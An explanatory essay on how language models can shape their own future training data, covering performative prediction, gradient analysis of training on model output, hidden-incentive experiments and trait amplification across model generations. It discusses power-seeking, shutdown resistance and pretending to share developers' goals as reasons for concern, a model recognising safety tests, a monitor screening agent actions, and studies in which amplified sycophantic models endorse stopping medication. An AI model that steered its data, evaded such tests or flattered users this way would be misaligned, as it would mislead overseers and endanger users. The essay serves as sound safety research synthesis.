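The subtracted term corrects for chance variation among the *n* concerts. The expected penalty then equals (*f*(*p*) − *p*)², which is zero only at 0.6. A prediction of 1 no longer reduces the expected penalty by making the outcome more certain.

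This would be hard to apply to text because the penalty needs at least two outcomes for every prediction. Most long passages appear only once in a corpus, so a developer sees only one continuation and can't estimate how unpredictable it was. Boeken and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to justify the assumption that all influence passes through an observed response.

### When the model's output becomes the data

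A model changes its own training data when its output goes straight into the next training set, even if no reader reacts to that output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a model that labels people as nurses or doctors and learns from a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. If the model always chooses the more common label when it can't tell, it labels every ambiguous person a nurse. Suppose all the new cases are ambiguous and each round of labelling doubles the dataset. The share of nurses then rises from 67% to 83% after one round and 92% after two.

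A model that randomly labels two thirds of these people as nurses keeps the share at 67%. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models' outputs match the bias of the training distribution, and they show that this condition limits how much bias can grow. Calibration doesn't correct existing bias, so if 67% was the wrong share to begin with, the loop preserves it.

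In the notation of the concert example, a perfectly calibrated model that trains only on its own output has *f*(*p*) = *p*. Every prediction is then a fixed point, so training doesn't move the model towards the correct one. Adding human text that the model hasn't influenced lowers the slope of *f* below 1 and leaves a single fixed point, the human frequency. Hardt's analysis of language models relies on such text as the stable signal.

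He also works out how slowly the correction happens when developers keep all earlier text. If every round adds *r* units of fresh human text and *g* units of model text, the remaining error after *t* rounds is roughly proportional to

$$t^{-r/(r+g)}$$

With equal amounts of human and model-generated text, reducing the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds, assuming unlimited samples and an unchanging human source.

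### When people write more like the model

People may change how they write in response to a model's output, and the picture-game experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strongly. When participants used either the chatbot's word or its alternative, they chose the chatbot's 72% of the time. If the two words were otherwise equally popular and the response is linear, people's use of a word rises from 28% to 72% as the chatbot goes from never using it to always using it, a slope of about 0.43.

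A slope below 1 means that the feedback loop would converge, and a slope of 0.43 means that feedback would multiply the effect of any lasting outside influence on a word's frequency by about 1.8. This estimate is probably too high for writing in general, because the participants had talked to the chatbot only minutes earlier and most people read many other sources.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker. The two podcast studies differ on how clearly the use of "delve" rose, and in the data of Yakura and colleagues it later fell again. Newer chatbots may have used the word less. But if people first imitated the same model output and then avoided it, no single response curve can describe what happened. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, and Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss extensions in which the data also depend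 on what happened earlier.

Imitation alone doesn't move a language away from its starting point. Suppose that people would write "tea" 70% of the time without chatbots, and that their usage moves halfway from there towards that of the chatbots they read. If each new model copies people's usage exactly, the gap between the model's rate and 70% halves in every generation, and both people and models return to 70%.

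The result changes if every model overuses a word a little, as early versions of ChatGPT did with "delve". If each model writes "tea" 10 percentage points more often than its training text does, and people ignore the models, people stay at 70% and the models at 80%. If people instead move halfway from 70% towards the models' frequency, the loop settles with people at 80% and models at 90%. In general, with an excess of *b* and a human response of strength *k*, the model's frequency settles *b*/(1 − *k*) above the original human frequency.

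Humans wrote every document used to train the models in this example, so even a perfect detector of model text would not make the training data causally independent of the models again.

Text from before the models existed restores causal independence, but it becomes out of date. In principle, conditional prediction could also solve the problem. If each document came with a record of the chatbot text its author had read, a model could learn how people write with and without that exposure, and a developer could ask it to write like someone who had read none. Nobody keeps such records for the web, and many authors could not supply them, since they may have picked up a word from a colleague who picked it up from a chatbot.

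## Whether training rewards a model for influencing its future data

The concert site's forecasts end up accurate or exaggerated depending on whether its training program credits them for the fans' reaction to them. For language models, a gradient calculation shows that ordinary training gives no such credit, but developers also shape models in ways other than gradient updates, which the calculation doesn't cover.

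### Why pretraining on human text is consequence-blind

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns from a fixed corpus, so its predictions don't change which word comes next. Suppose that 60% of the two-word sentences in a corpus begin with "tea" and the rest with "coffee". After "tea" the next word is always the same, and after "coffee" two words are equally likely. An accurate model has a loss of 1.37 bits per sentence. Raising its probability for "tea" to 0.9 would raise the loss to 1.82 bits, because 40% of the sentences would still begin with "coffee".

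If the model wrote the sentences itself, the same change would reduce its average loss from 1.37 to 0.57 bits, because it would mostly write the easy sentence. Pretraining never measures this reduction. The example is based on a toy model that a commenter posted under janus's 2023 essay on consequence-blindness.

Consequence-blind training can still reward thinking ahead. In janus's example of a chess game, working out the opponent's replies helps a model predict the next move. In a transformer, later predictions also reuse calculations made at earlier words, so training shapes those calculations to help predict both the next word and later ones. In informal experiments, janus and colleagues removed this effect from four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and compared them with four ordinary ones. The change worsened predictions only slightly in the smallest model and more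 in larger ones, but janus called the experiments preliminary and gave no numbers.

Many people concerned with AI safety found consequence-blindness reassuring. A system that picks actions for their effects might gather resources, resist being switched off, or pretend to share its developers' goals, because these actions help with almost any other aim. A model that ignores the effects of its predictions lacks this reason to take them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) likewise assume a predictor that makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never chooses early predictions to make later ones easier. They think such a predictor would be safer to build on than most alternatives.

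The lack of a training incentive to influence the future is only partly reassuring. A consequence-blind model that predicts a power-hungry politician's words will produce power-hungry words, which have consequences if anyone acts on them. janus also warns that a model may not learn the goal its training rewards. Training without an incentive to influence the future could still produce a model that tries to, for instance because it learned to imitate people who do.

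### What changes when a copy of the model wrote the text

A commenter objected to janus's claim that training on model-generated text undermines consequence-blindness, arguing that nothing recursive happens because the earlier model and the new one are separate. For a single training run, we can settle the disagreement by examining the gradient.

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to a text *x*. If the model writes the text that it is scored on, its expected loss is its own entropy, and the gradient of that loss has two parts:

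$$\nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}=\underbrace{-\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)}_{\text{scoring term}}+\underbrace{\sum_x\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}_{\text{sampling term}}$$

The scoring term measures how the loss changes when the model assigns different probabilities to the same texts. The sampling term measures how the loss changes because the model would write different texts.

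Now suppose a frozen copy of the model wrote the texts. Changing the model can't change what the copy wrote, so only the scoring term remains. That term is zero, because $p_\theta(x)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$ equals $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$, and the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. So training on a perfect copy's text doesn't change the model on average.

In a coin-flip example, the frozen copy produces heads with probability 0.6, and the new model starts from the same value. Training on each head pushes the new model's probability of heads up with a strength of 1/0.6, and training on each tail pushes it down with a strength of 1/0.4. Heads come up 60% of the time and tails 40%, so the average push is 1 in each direction and the two cancel.

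If the gradient also ran through the sampling, the scoring term would still be zero, but the sampling term would be

$$\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}=\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx-0.585\text{ bits}$$

per unit of *p*. Raising the probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.61 would lower the loss by about 0.006 bits, so training would raise it, and would keep raising it until every toss came up heads.

| Model's probability of heads | Loss on the frozen copy's tosses | Loss on the model's own tosses |
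| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| 0.7 | 1.004 bits | 0.881 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.420 bits | 0.469 bits |

Ordinary training uses the losses on the frozen copy's tosses, where 0.6 is best, so the commenter is right about a single run. If the predecessor isn't an exact copy, the scoring term pulls the new model towards the predecessor's frequencies, which is imitation. The result also holds when the model trains on text it wrote a moment ago, provided the program treats that text as data and doesn't trace the gradient back through the writing step.

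Finite samples also make a loop lose entropy, but in a random direction. Without the sampling term, about 40% of coin loops that start with a 0.6 probability of heads would end with only tails. With an exact sampling term, all of them would end with only heads. Larger samples would slow the random loss but not the loss caused by the sampling term.

A consistent shift toward heads doesn't by itself prove that training rewards influence, because sampling at a temperature below 1 also favours heads every time. In that case, the new model is only imitating text that the sampling made more predictable. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to know how the text was sampled and what the training program did with it.

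### How developers could restore the sampling term

A filter can have the same effect as a gradient through the sampling, because it favours results that the model predicts well. Suppose that a model generates coin tosses, 60% of them heads. A developer keeps each toss with a probability equal to the model's own probability for that result, then trains the next model on the kept tosses. As this process repeats, the share of heads rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. One of the self-checks that Song and colleagues tried on code models similarly kept the quarter of the programs that the model could predict best.

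Reinforcement learning includes a sampling term by design, because it raises the average reward by changing which texts the model writes. If the reward were the logarithm of the text's probability under a frozen copy of the model, the update would follow exactly the sampling term with its sign reversed, so maximising the reward would lower the entropy. Rewards usually depend on something else, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a person approves of it. Training then favours text that raises the reward in any way, including ways the developer didn't intend. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system trained on human feedback can improve its results by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

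Training rewards a model for its influence only when that influence affects what the developer measures. If a rater scores one answer and the conversation ends there, training doesn't reward the model for how that answer changes next year's web. It does reward the model for using its early words to set up later ones. In an early Alignment Forum post on testing for this behavior, Murphy and co-authors therefore expected models to optimize for more than the next word after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

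Falling entropy is poor evidence that training rewards predictability, even after reinforcement learning. Two popular reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, limit how far one update can change the model. Park and colleagues, cited in *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), found that these limits lower entropy even when the rewards are random.

Developers also compare whole models and keep the best. Suppose one version of the coin model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.7. If the developer scores both on a stored sample of human tosses with 60% heads, the 0.6 version has the lower loss, 0.971 bits against 1.004. If the developer instead deploys each version and scores it on the tosses it produces, the 0.7 version has the lower loss, 0.881 bits against 0.971. This second comparison rewards a model for influencing its data, even if each version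 was trained in the ordinary way, without regard to the consequences of its outputs.

Continual training on deployed outputs is an intermediate case. Each update still treats its data as fixed, so frequent updates don't by themselves add a sampling term, but they give a filter or a comparison more chances to take effect before anyone notices. Another commenter on janus's post became more worried about this after cheap fine-tuning methods made short feedback loops practical, but admitted they hadn't worked out the argument in detail.

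### Tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied this difference between training and selection in 2020. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learner causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. They are concerned with learners that cause unwanted shifts because those shifts make the learners' task easier. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist.

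In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The honest prediction for each is its average, zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the lever, the other number will be zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the lever and zero for the other number every round lowers the average loss to about 1.25, because the lever's squared error rises from 1 to 1.25 while the other number's falls from 1 to zero.

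Plain gradient descent passed the test. In each round, the loss compares the lever prediction with the lever's actual value, and the gradient pulls the prediction towards zero. The lever prediction can reduce the loss on the other number, but only a round later, and the gradient doesn't include that effect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed the test, even though the loss function and the learners' own gradient descent had not changed. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for the lever has a lower loss than learners that do not, so the outer loop copies it.

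The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The agent was trained only on the current round's reward, so it should have learned to defect. It did so without an outer loop, but with population-based training it often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

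Some populations cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every round, so the outer loop's longer time horizon can't fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues therefore looked for another mechanism. An agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating in the previous round, and its earlier cooperation raises its current reward. Selection based on current reward can therefore favor agents that cooperate.

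An experiment with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, isolated the effect by using no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time, because cooperation had usually followed cooperation and so its average reward looked as good as defection's. These failures occurred only when the agent started with one artificial memory of defecting and an opening state of cooperation. From an ordinary start, it always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting a learner's horizon to a single round doesn't guarantee that it ignores later ones.

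Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through several copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner. This cut the undesired behaviour to near its normal level in both tests and eliminated the Q-learning failures. However, in a small population with an outer loop that acted after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

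### The recommender simulation

The same researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic. Users returned more often if they liked what they saw and less often if they didn't. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and the site put that article first.

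With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and who used the site and what they liked also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Greater accuracy might explain part of the extra change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more change above it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

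In this simulation, context swapping had no noticeable effect on the changes in the audience under population-based training, and without an outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suspect that it works poorly here because the copies of the site diverge, so the best prediction for one audience is wrong for another. This matters for any real use of the method because real groups of readers also differ.

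The simulated users were designed to change, and the site would have altered its audience under any training method. The experiments show that an outer loop can increase such a shift, but they don't show how large the effect would be on a real platform, and none of the learners was a language model.

Language models trained on the public web may get some of the protection of context swapping because they share an environment. If one company's model made web text more predictable, rival models would also predict that text better, so the first company would gain little advantage when the models were compared on it. The protection is weaker when a company trains and tests each model on its own users' conversations, because the company then keeps the benefit, and when one company's models generate most of the model-written text on the web. Nobody has measured either effect.

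### Testing language models, and models that build models

In November 2023, Krueger proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on pretrained language models. The test evaluates learning methods, so a researcher who applies it to a finished model needs a way to give the model its goal. The researcher could describe the goal in a prompt, but Krueger thought a failure would then be hard to interpret and might depend on the wording. He preferred to fine-tune the model in the test environment with rewards for the current round only. If the model still cooperated with its future self, he would count that as fairly strong evidence that it was malign.

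A reader replied that a model might cooperate only because it was imitating a person who plans ahead. Krueger suggested making the test very different from anything in the training data, perhaps by using an invented language. He also noted that a capable, malign model might recognise the test, especially since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

No one appears to have published results from running this test on a language model. Another approach, which needs no fine-tuning, is to look for words that are rare in the training text but always lead to very predictable sentences. A model that steered towards text that is easy to predict would give those words more probability than their frequency justifies. The coin calculation implies that a purely pretrained model would not.

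Models have also gained ways to influence their successors other than through training text. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involves at least close collaboration between people and AI, and Claude is not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

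Such work could include writing the code that filters a corpus, choosing which synthetic documents to generate, or building the tests used to choose between candidate models, though the published figures don't list these tasks separately. A model doing any of these jobs could affect its successor more than any ordinary web page could. The frozen-copy calculation doesn't cover this influence, because it concerns only the text a model trains on.

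A model can have an opportunity to influence its successor without being rewarded for doing so. If developers reward a model for completing research tasks and judge those tasks by how well the next model performs, anything that raises that performance also raises the model's reward. If they instead judge each piece of code by separate tests when the model submits it, the successor's later behaviour doesn't affect the reward.

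Supervision also limits what a model can do with an opportunity to influence its future data. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. The rate doesn't show how many of the blocked decisions concerned training data, or how many harmful decisions the monitor missed.

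### What training data leave open

Even if training never rewards influence, a model may take its own influence into account once people use it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on historical data doesn't determine whether it will. The model's predictions never affected its training text, so it had no reason to learn to allow for their effects. But training also gave it no reason to ignore those effects, because the text contains no case in which the model's prediction should have changed the world and didn't.

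The concert site shows how two rules can fit the same data. Suppose it trains only on concerts from before it existed, 30% of which sold out. One rule predicts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and the other predicts what will happen once people have seen it. Both rules give 0.3 on the old concerts, because nobody had seen a forecast, so they have the same loss on every training example. For next month's concerts, the first rule still gives 0.3, while the second gives 0.6, the forecast that comes true after fans react to it.

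Which rule a model learns therefore depends on how it generalises, and some of the training data favour each rule. The data include many examples of forecasters who consider how readers will respond to their forecasts. But ordinary writers produce far more of the corpus, and few of them consider whether their next sentence will affect the world.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that accounts for the influence of its predictions and chooses the most accurate one it can make come true. Such a model would favour outcomes that are easy to predict, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They consider this behaviour plausible, and dangerous if it happens, but don't claim that models generally maximise accuracy in this way.

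Hubinger and colleagues' remedies rely on choosing the question carefully. A user can ask about a time before the model existed, which its output can't affect, or about a world in which people ignored the forecast because of a random draw they had agreed on in advance. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about the random draw, because other models might predict the ignored forecast and people might act on those predictions. They see somewhat more hope in asking about worlds with no powerful AI.

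Training on model-generated text makes the ambiguity harder to avoid. If a close predecessor influenced the corpus, the training text contains something like self-reference, as Hubinger and colleagues note. For example, the corpus might include the predecessor's forecasts and what happened after people read them. A successor can learn from these how the public responds to such forecasts. Whether it uses this pattern in its own output depends on whether it represents itself as the same kind of forecaster.

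The commenter who objected that the two models are separate also suggested that a model predicting a near-copy of itself could reuse the calculation that produces its own output. Similarly, a person predicting a clone may find it easier to consult their own thoughts than to simulate the clone's. Training on stored text would correct any mismatch between the two models' outputs, but nothing would correct it when the model is producing the text itself.

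### Whether models recognise their own text

Researchers who ask models directly whether they wrote a text have found mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three earlier studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own text from other text, and Laine and colleagues found that some models did this clearly better than chance. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models chose whichever answer looked best to them.

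Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models write 2,000 short texts and then judge who wrote each one. The models correctly said whether they had written a text 82.1% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% of the time for texts of about 500. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. The models picked the correct author from a list of all ten between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

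On the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5's written reasoning leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. Answers to direct questions about authorship therefore depend on a model's beliefs about AI companies and its caution, as well as its ability to recognise its own writing. The models in the study are also more than a year old.

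Asvin G. and Lindsey used a test that doesn't depend on what a model reports. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers while the researchers measured the entropy of its next-word predictions. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero in those with around 2 billion.

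The pretrained Llama model behind one of these chat models showed no such gap. Asvin G. and Lindsey also examined successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The gap was absent after pretraining and appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, but only for text that the model read as its own turn in a chat. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended the gap to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it slightly.

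The gap appeared before reinforcement learning, so explaining it doesn't require a reward for influencing later text. Entropy can also be lower without the model recognizing the text as its own. A model's own text consists mostly of words to which it assigned high probability, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising words lower the entropy of the next prediction. When they altered the model's internal representation of surprise, the entropy of its predictions moved in the same direction. They think this mechanism explains at least part of the gap.

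They found a separate mechanism when they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model whether someone else had inserted the opening words of its answer. For five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one that matched the inserted topic. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model was apparently comparing the opening words with the answer it had been about to give. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a similar check for consistency between a model's earlier intentions and its text.

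That check can't help a model recognise its predecessor's writing in a corpus, because the model is reading the document for the first time and has no earlier intention to compare it with. It would have to rely on style or on how predictable the words are. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested two pretrained models and found no sign that predictability distinguished a model's own text from text by others.

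These findings partly conflict with janus's report that larger models often detect that they are generating text. janus suggested that they can do this because generated text drifts away from the training distribution. In the pretrained Llama model, entropy fell as the model wrote at low temperatures and rose at a high one, so a change in predictability could be a clue that the text was generated. At a temperature of 1, entropy stayed roughly flat, though the model might have detected something else about its text. The test used only 20 continuations at each temperature. Asvin G. and Lindsey also didn't test long agent tasks, in which a model's own words alternate with documents and tool outputs, although much of the model-written text in later training data may come from such tasks.

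## Which traits pass from one model generation to the next

A model can pick up its predecessor's habits by imitating its text, even without recognising where the text came from. If a chatbot flatters its users and the next model trains on its conversations, the next model will probably flatter users too. Over further generations, the flattery may fade, stay at about the same level, or grow.

By early 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google Brain were developing ways to train models on model output. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites draft answers, and a model chooses the better answer from each pair. Experiments with such methods had found more benefit than harm. But the methods let a flawed model write, and sometimes judge, the next model's examples, so some people concerned with AI safety worried that the methods would amplify the flaws.

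### Seven implanted traits

The broadest test of this worry is *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect). Roe and colleagues gave each language model one of seven traits: mystical "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and "misalignment", which they taught with examples of risky financial advice.

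The researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of model-written examples of a trait to produce a seed model. The seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday life, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers. Every later cycle also began from the initial model, so only text passed from one generation to the next. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait in answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

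Most traits persisted or decayed. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles. Traits grew stronger in some runs, but those runs were sensitive to small changes. A model seeded with 24 superstitious examples became more superstitious when each cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples its score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

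To imitate pretraining on web pages, Roe and colleagues also had models write documents from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". They tested three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs (4.4%) amplified the trait. Five of these runs involved bliss, five involved pessimism about NVIDIA and two involved misalignment.

Some of the amplified chat runs were then repeated with new random seeds. With the original seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again (25.3%). When the seed model was also retrained, only one of 170 did (0.6%). The lower figure understates how reproducible amplification is, because a retrained seed model often didn't have the trait at all and so had nothing to amplify. Small changes in training can greatly affect how strongly a seed model shows a trait. In one case, going from 14 to 16 examples of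 hopelessness raised its score from just over 5 to more than 40.

When runs were repeated with the original seed model, none of 20 amplified superstition again, which suggests that the first results were luck. But 20 of 30 amplified hopelessness again, so some seed models probably had a real tendency to produce more hopeless successors.

The 15-point criterion can also miss amplification of traits that start out strong. Roe and colleagues chose some seed sets to push the starting score above 80, and a model that starts above 85 can't gain 15 points on a scale that ends at 100.

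Amplified models usually became less coherent. One superstitious model reached nearly the maximum score by writing little except lucky emojis, and a misaligned one produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural safeguard, since such a model would be useless. The safeguard was weaker for sycophancy. Sycophantic models repeated stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent, and they congratulated users who planned to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

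### Why repeated preference training amplifies

Amplification was reliable in only one kind of training that Roe and colleagues tried, direct preference optimisation (DPO) with each cycle continuing from the previous cycle's parameters. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In their experiment, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version best.

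Under this continual training, bliss and superstition increased strongly in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, contempt for humanity increased moderately, and misalignment barely increased. The amplification mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model.

A simple calculation shows why restarting matters. Let $g_t$ be the difference between the log-odds of the trait in model *t* and in the initial model. The preferred answers show the trait more often than the rejected ones by exactly this difference. Suppose that a cycle of training adds a multiple *s* of the difference to whatever model the cycle started from. Then

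$$g_{t+1}=(1+s)\,g_t\ \text{ if training continues},\qquad g_{t+1}=s\,g_t\ \text{ if it restarts.}$$

The table uses *s* = 0.5 and assumes that the initial model gives superstitious answers 10% of the time and the seed model 20%.

| Cycles after the seed model | Training continues | Training restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 63% | 11% |
| 4 | 87% | 10% |

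Restarting works in this calculation only because *s* is below 1. If a developer trained each cycle with DPO until the loss stopped falling, *s* would be 1/β, where β is a setting that penalises departures from the starting model. The experiments used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, so *s* would be at least 2.5, and the trait would grow even with restarts. Most runs stopped far short of that point, after a single pass over at most a few hundred pairs. The only restarted set-up in which Roe and colleagues saw a rise combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and there the score stopped rising after the second cycle. A developer who trained closer to convergence might therefore get less protection from restarting than these experiments suggest.

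Roe and colleagues found no clear amplification when they trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarts or preference pairs, so continuing from the previous parameters isn't enough to cause it. This agrees with the frozen-copy calculation, in which text from an exact copy of a model doesn't, on average, push the model in any direction. Preference pairs do push it, because the preferred and rejected answers differ. With these pairs, the trait amplified whether the rejected answers came from the initial model or from the model two cycles earlier.

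In most of the continual runs that amplified superstition, coherence scores stayed high, though sentences became much shorter in some runs. The models' next-word choices also became more varied at first, so the trait wasn't rising just because the models were collapsing into one repeated answer. Roe and colleagues consider amplification with high coherence the most concerning case, because a model can become more biased while it still appears to work. They suggest that companies updating a model on user feedback watch for sycophancy, exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging, which raters may reward. Restarting from the initial model would help, but the developer would lose the improvements from earlier updates.

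No real users took part, and real preferences wouldn't always favour the latest model. The experiments also used small datasets, single questions instead of long conversations, and only two model families. After the first cycle, the loops contained no fresh human text, and the seed examples were often extreme. These choices probably made amplification more likely than in ordinary training, and Roe and colleagues didn't test whether their results hold for frontier models.

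### Drift towards the prior

A theory from the study of cultural evolution could explain why most of the implanted traits decayed. In iterated learning, each person in a chain learns a language or skill from what the previous person produced. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners have the same prior (their expectations before seeing any data) and update it by Bayes' rule, the chain converges to that prior, whatever the first learner was taught. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this result to language models.

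Suppose that the prior expects superstitious answers 5% of the time and carries as much weight as 20 observed answers. A learner who sees *n* answers, a fraction $q_t$ of them superstitious, ends up on average at

$$q_{t+1}=\frac{n\,q_t+20\times 0.05}{n+20}$$

Each generation keeps *n*/(*n* + 20) of its predecessor's distance from the prior. The table shows a chain whose first model is superstitious 60% of the time.

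| Answers per generation | After 1 generation | After 6 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 38% | 8% | 5% |
| 250 | 56% | 40% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 54% | 42% |

The real experiments followed a similar pattern, with larger samples preserving traits better. Chance also has a larger effect on small samples. If a model gives superstitious answers 40% of the time, the share in a sample of 30 answers typically differs from 40% by 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in a sample of 1,000. A few samples with unusually many superstitious answers could therefore produce the occasional run in which the trait is amplified.

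*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe and colleagues) and *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) may be compatible, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. Ren and colleagues prove, under Bayesian assumptions, that biases already in a model's prior grow in an iterated loop, and they found such growth in an experiment on answer length. Under this drift toward the prior, a trait that starts below its prior level will rise. Roe and colleagues mostly implanted traits that the initial model barely had. Those traits started above their prior level, so the same drift would make them decay.

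### Ten generations of language change

Guo and colleagues tested iterated learning on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of 10 generations, they had the current model write 50,000 passages, then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those passages to make the next model. They ran each condition five times.

Llama 2's English became more regular over successive generations. The share of regular forms in a set of test verbs rose from 62% to 87%, compared with about 61% in human writing. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the more common "went" was still in use in the tenth. German and Turkish also became more regular. Rare sentence patterns disappeared before common ones. Patterns that depend on the conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for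 purely grammatical patterns.

Guo and colleagues rely most on a measure of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning, on which human text scores 0.43. Ordinary theories of model collapse predict that this score will decline steadily. Iterated learning predicts that structure first becomes more systematic, because systematic patterns are easier to learn, and then breaks down unless something rewards successful communication. In the Llama 2 experiment, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a chain that started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains ended close together, as expected if both were approaching the same prior. The score stayed at 0.48 when a larger model selected the passages that conveyed information best, and fell to 0.33 when the selection was random.

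It is less clear what the prior is. Every generation restarted from a model that had learned from human text. If the prior were just that model's existing tendencies, the chain should have settled near the human share of regular verbs, but it overshot by 26 percentage points. The prior might instead be a preference for simple rules in how neural networks learn. The sampling settings are another possible cause of the overshoot, because the models sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and discarded the least likely words at each step. Temperature clearly affected the speed of change, as the structure score peaked in the second generation at a temperature of 0.5 and in the fourth at 1. Guo and colleagues call the link to Bayesian learning a structural correspondence and leave open when fine-tuning would approximate Bayes' rule.

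### Evidence that existing biases grow

Two studies of social and political bias found more growth than Roe and colleagues did. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and now very old model, on 1,518 American political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then continued passages from these articles, and the next generation trained on the continuations. A classifier labelled each generated article as left, centre or right.

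Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and 47.9% were centrist. The right-leaning share was 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. In the loop, it rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. Successive versions of one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy increasingly presented the policy as strong and effective.

The classifier had learned from human articles and had to give one of its three labels even to garbled text. GPT-2's text became much less coherent in later generations, so the classifier may have mislabelled some of it. The immigration example suggests that at least part of the shift was real.

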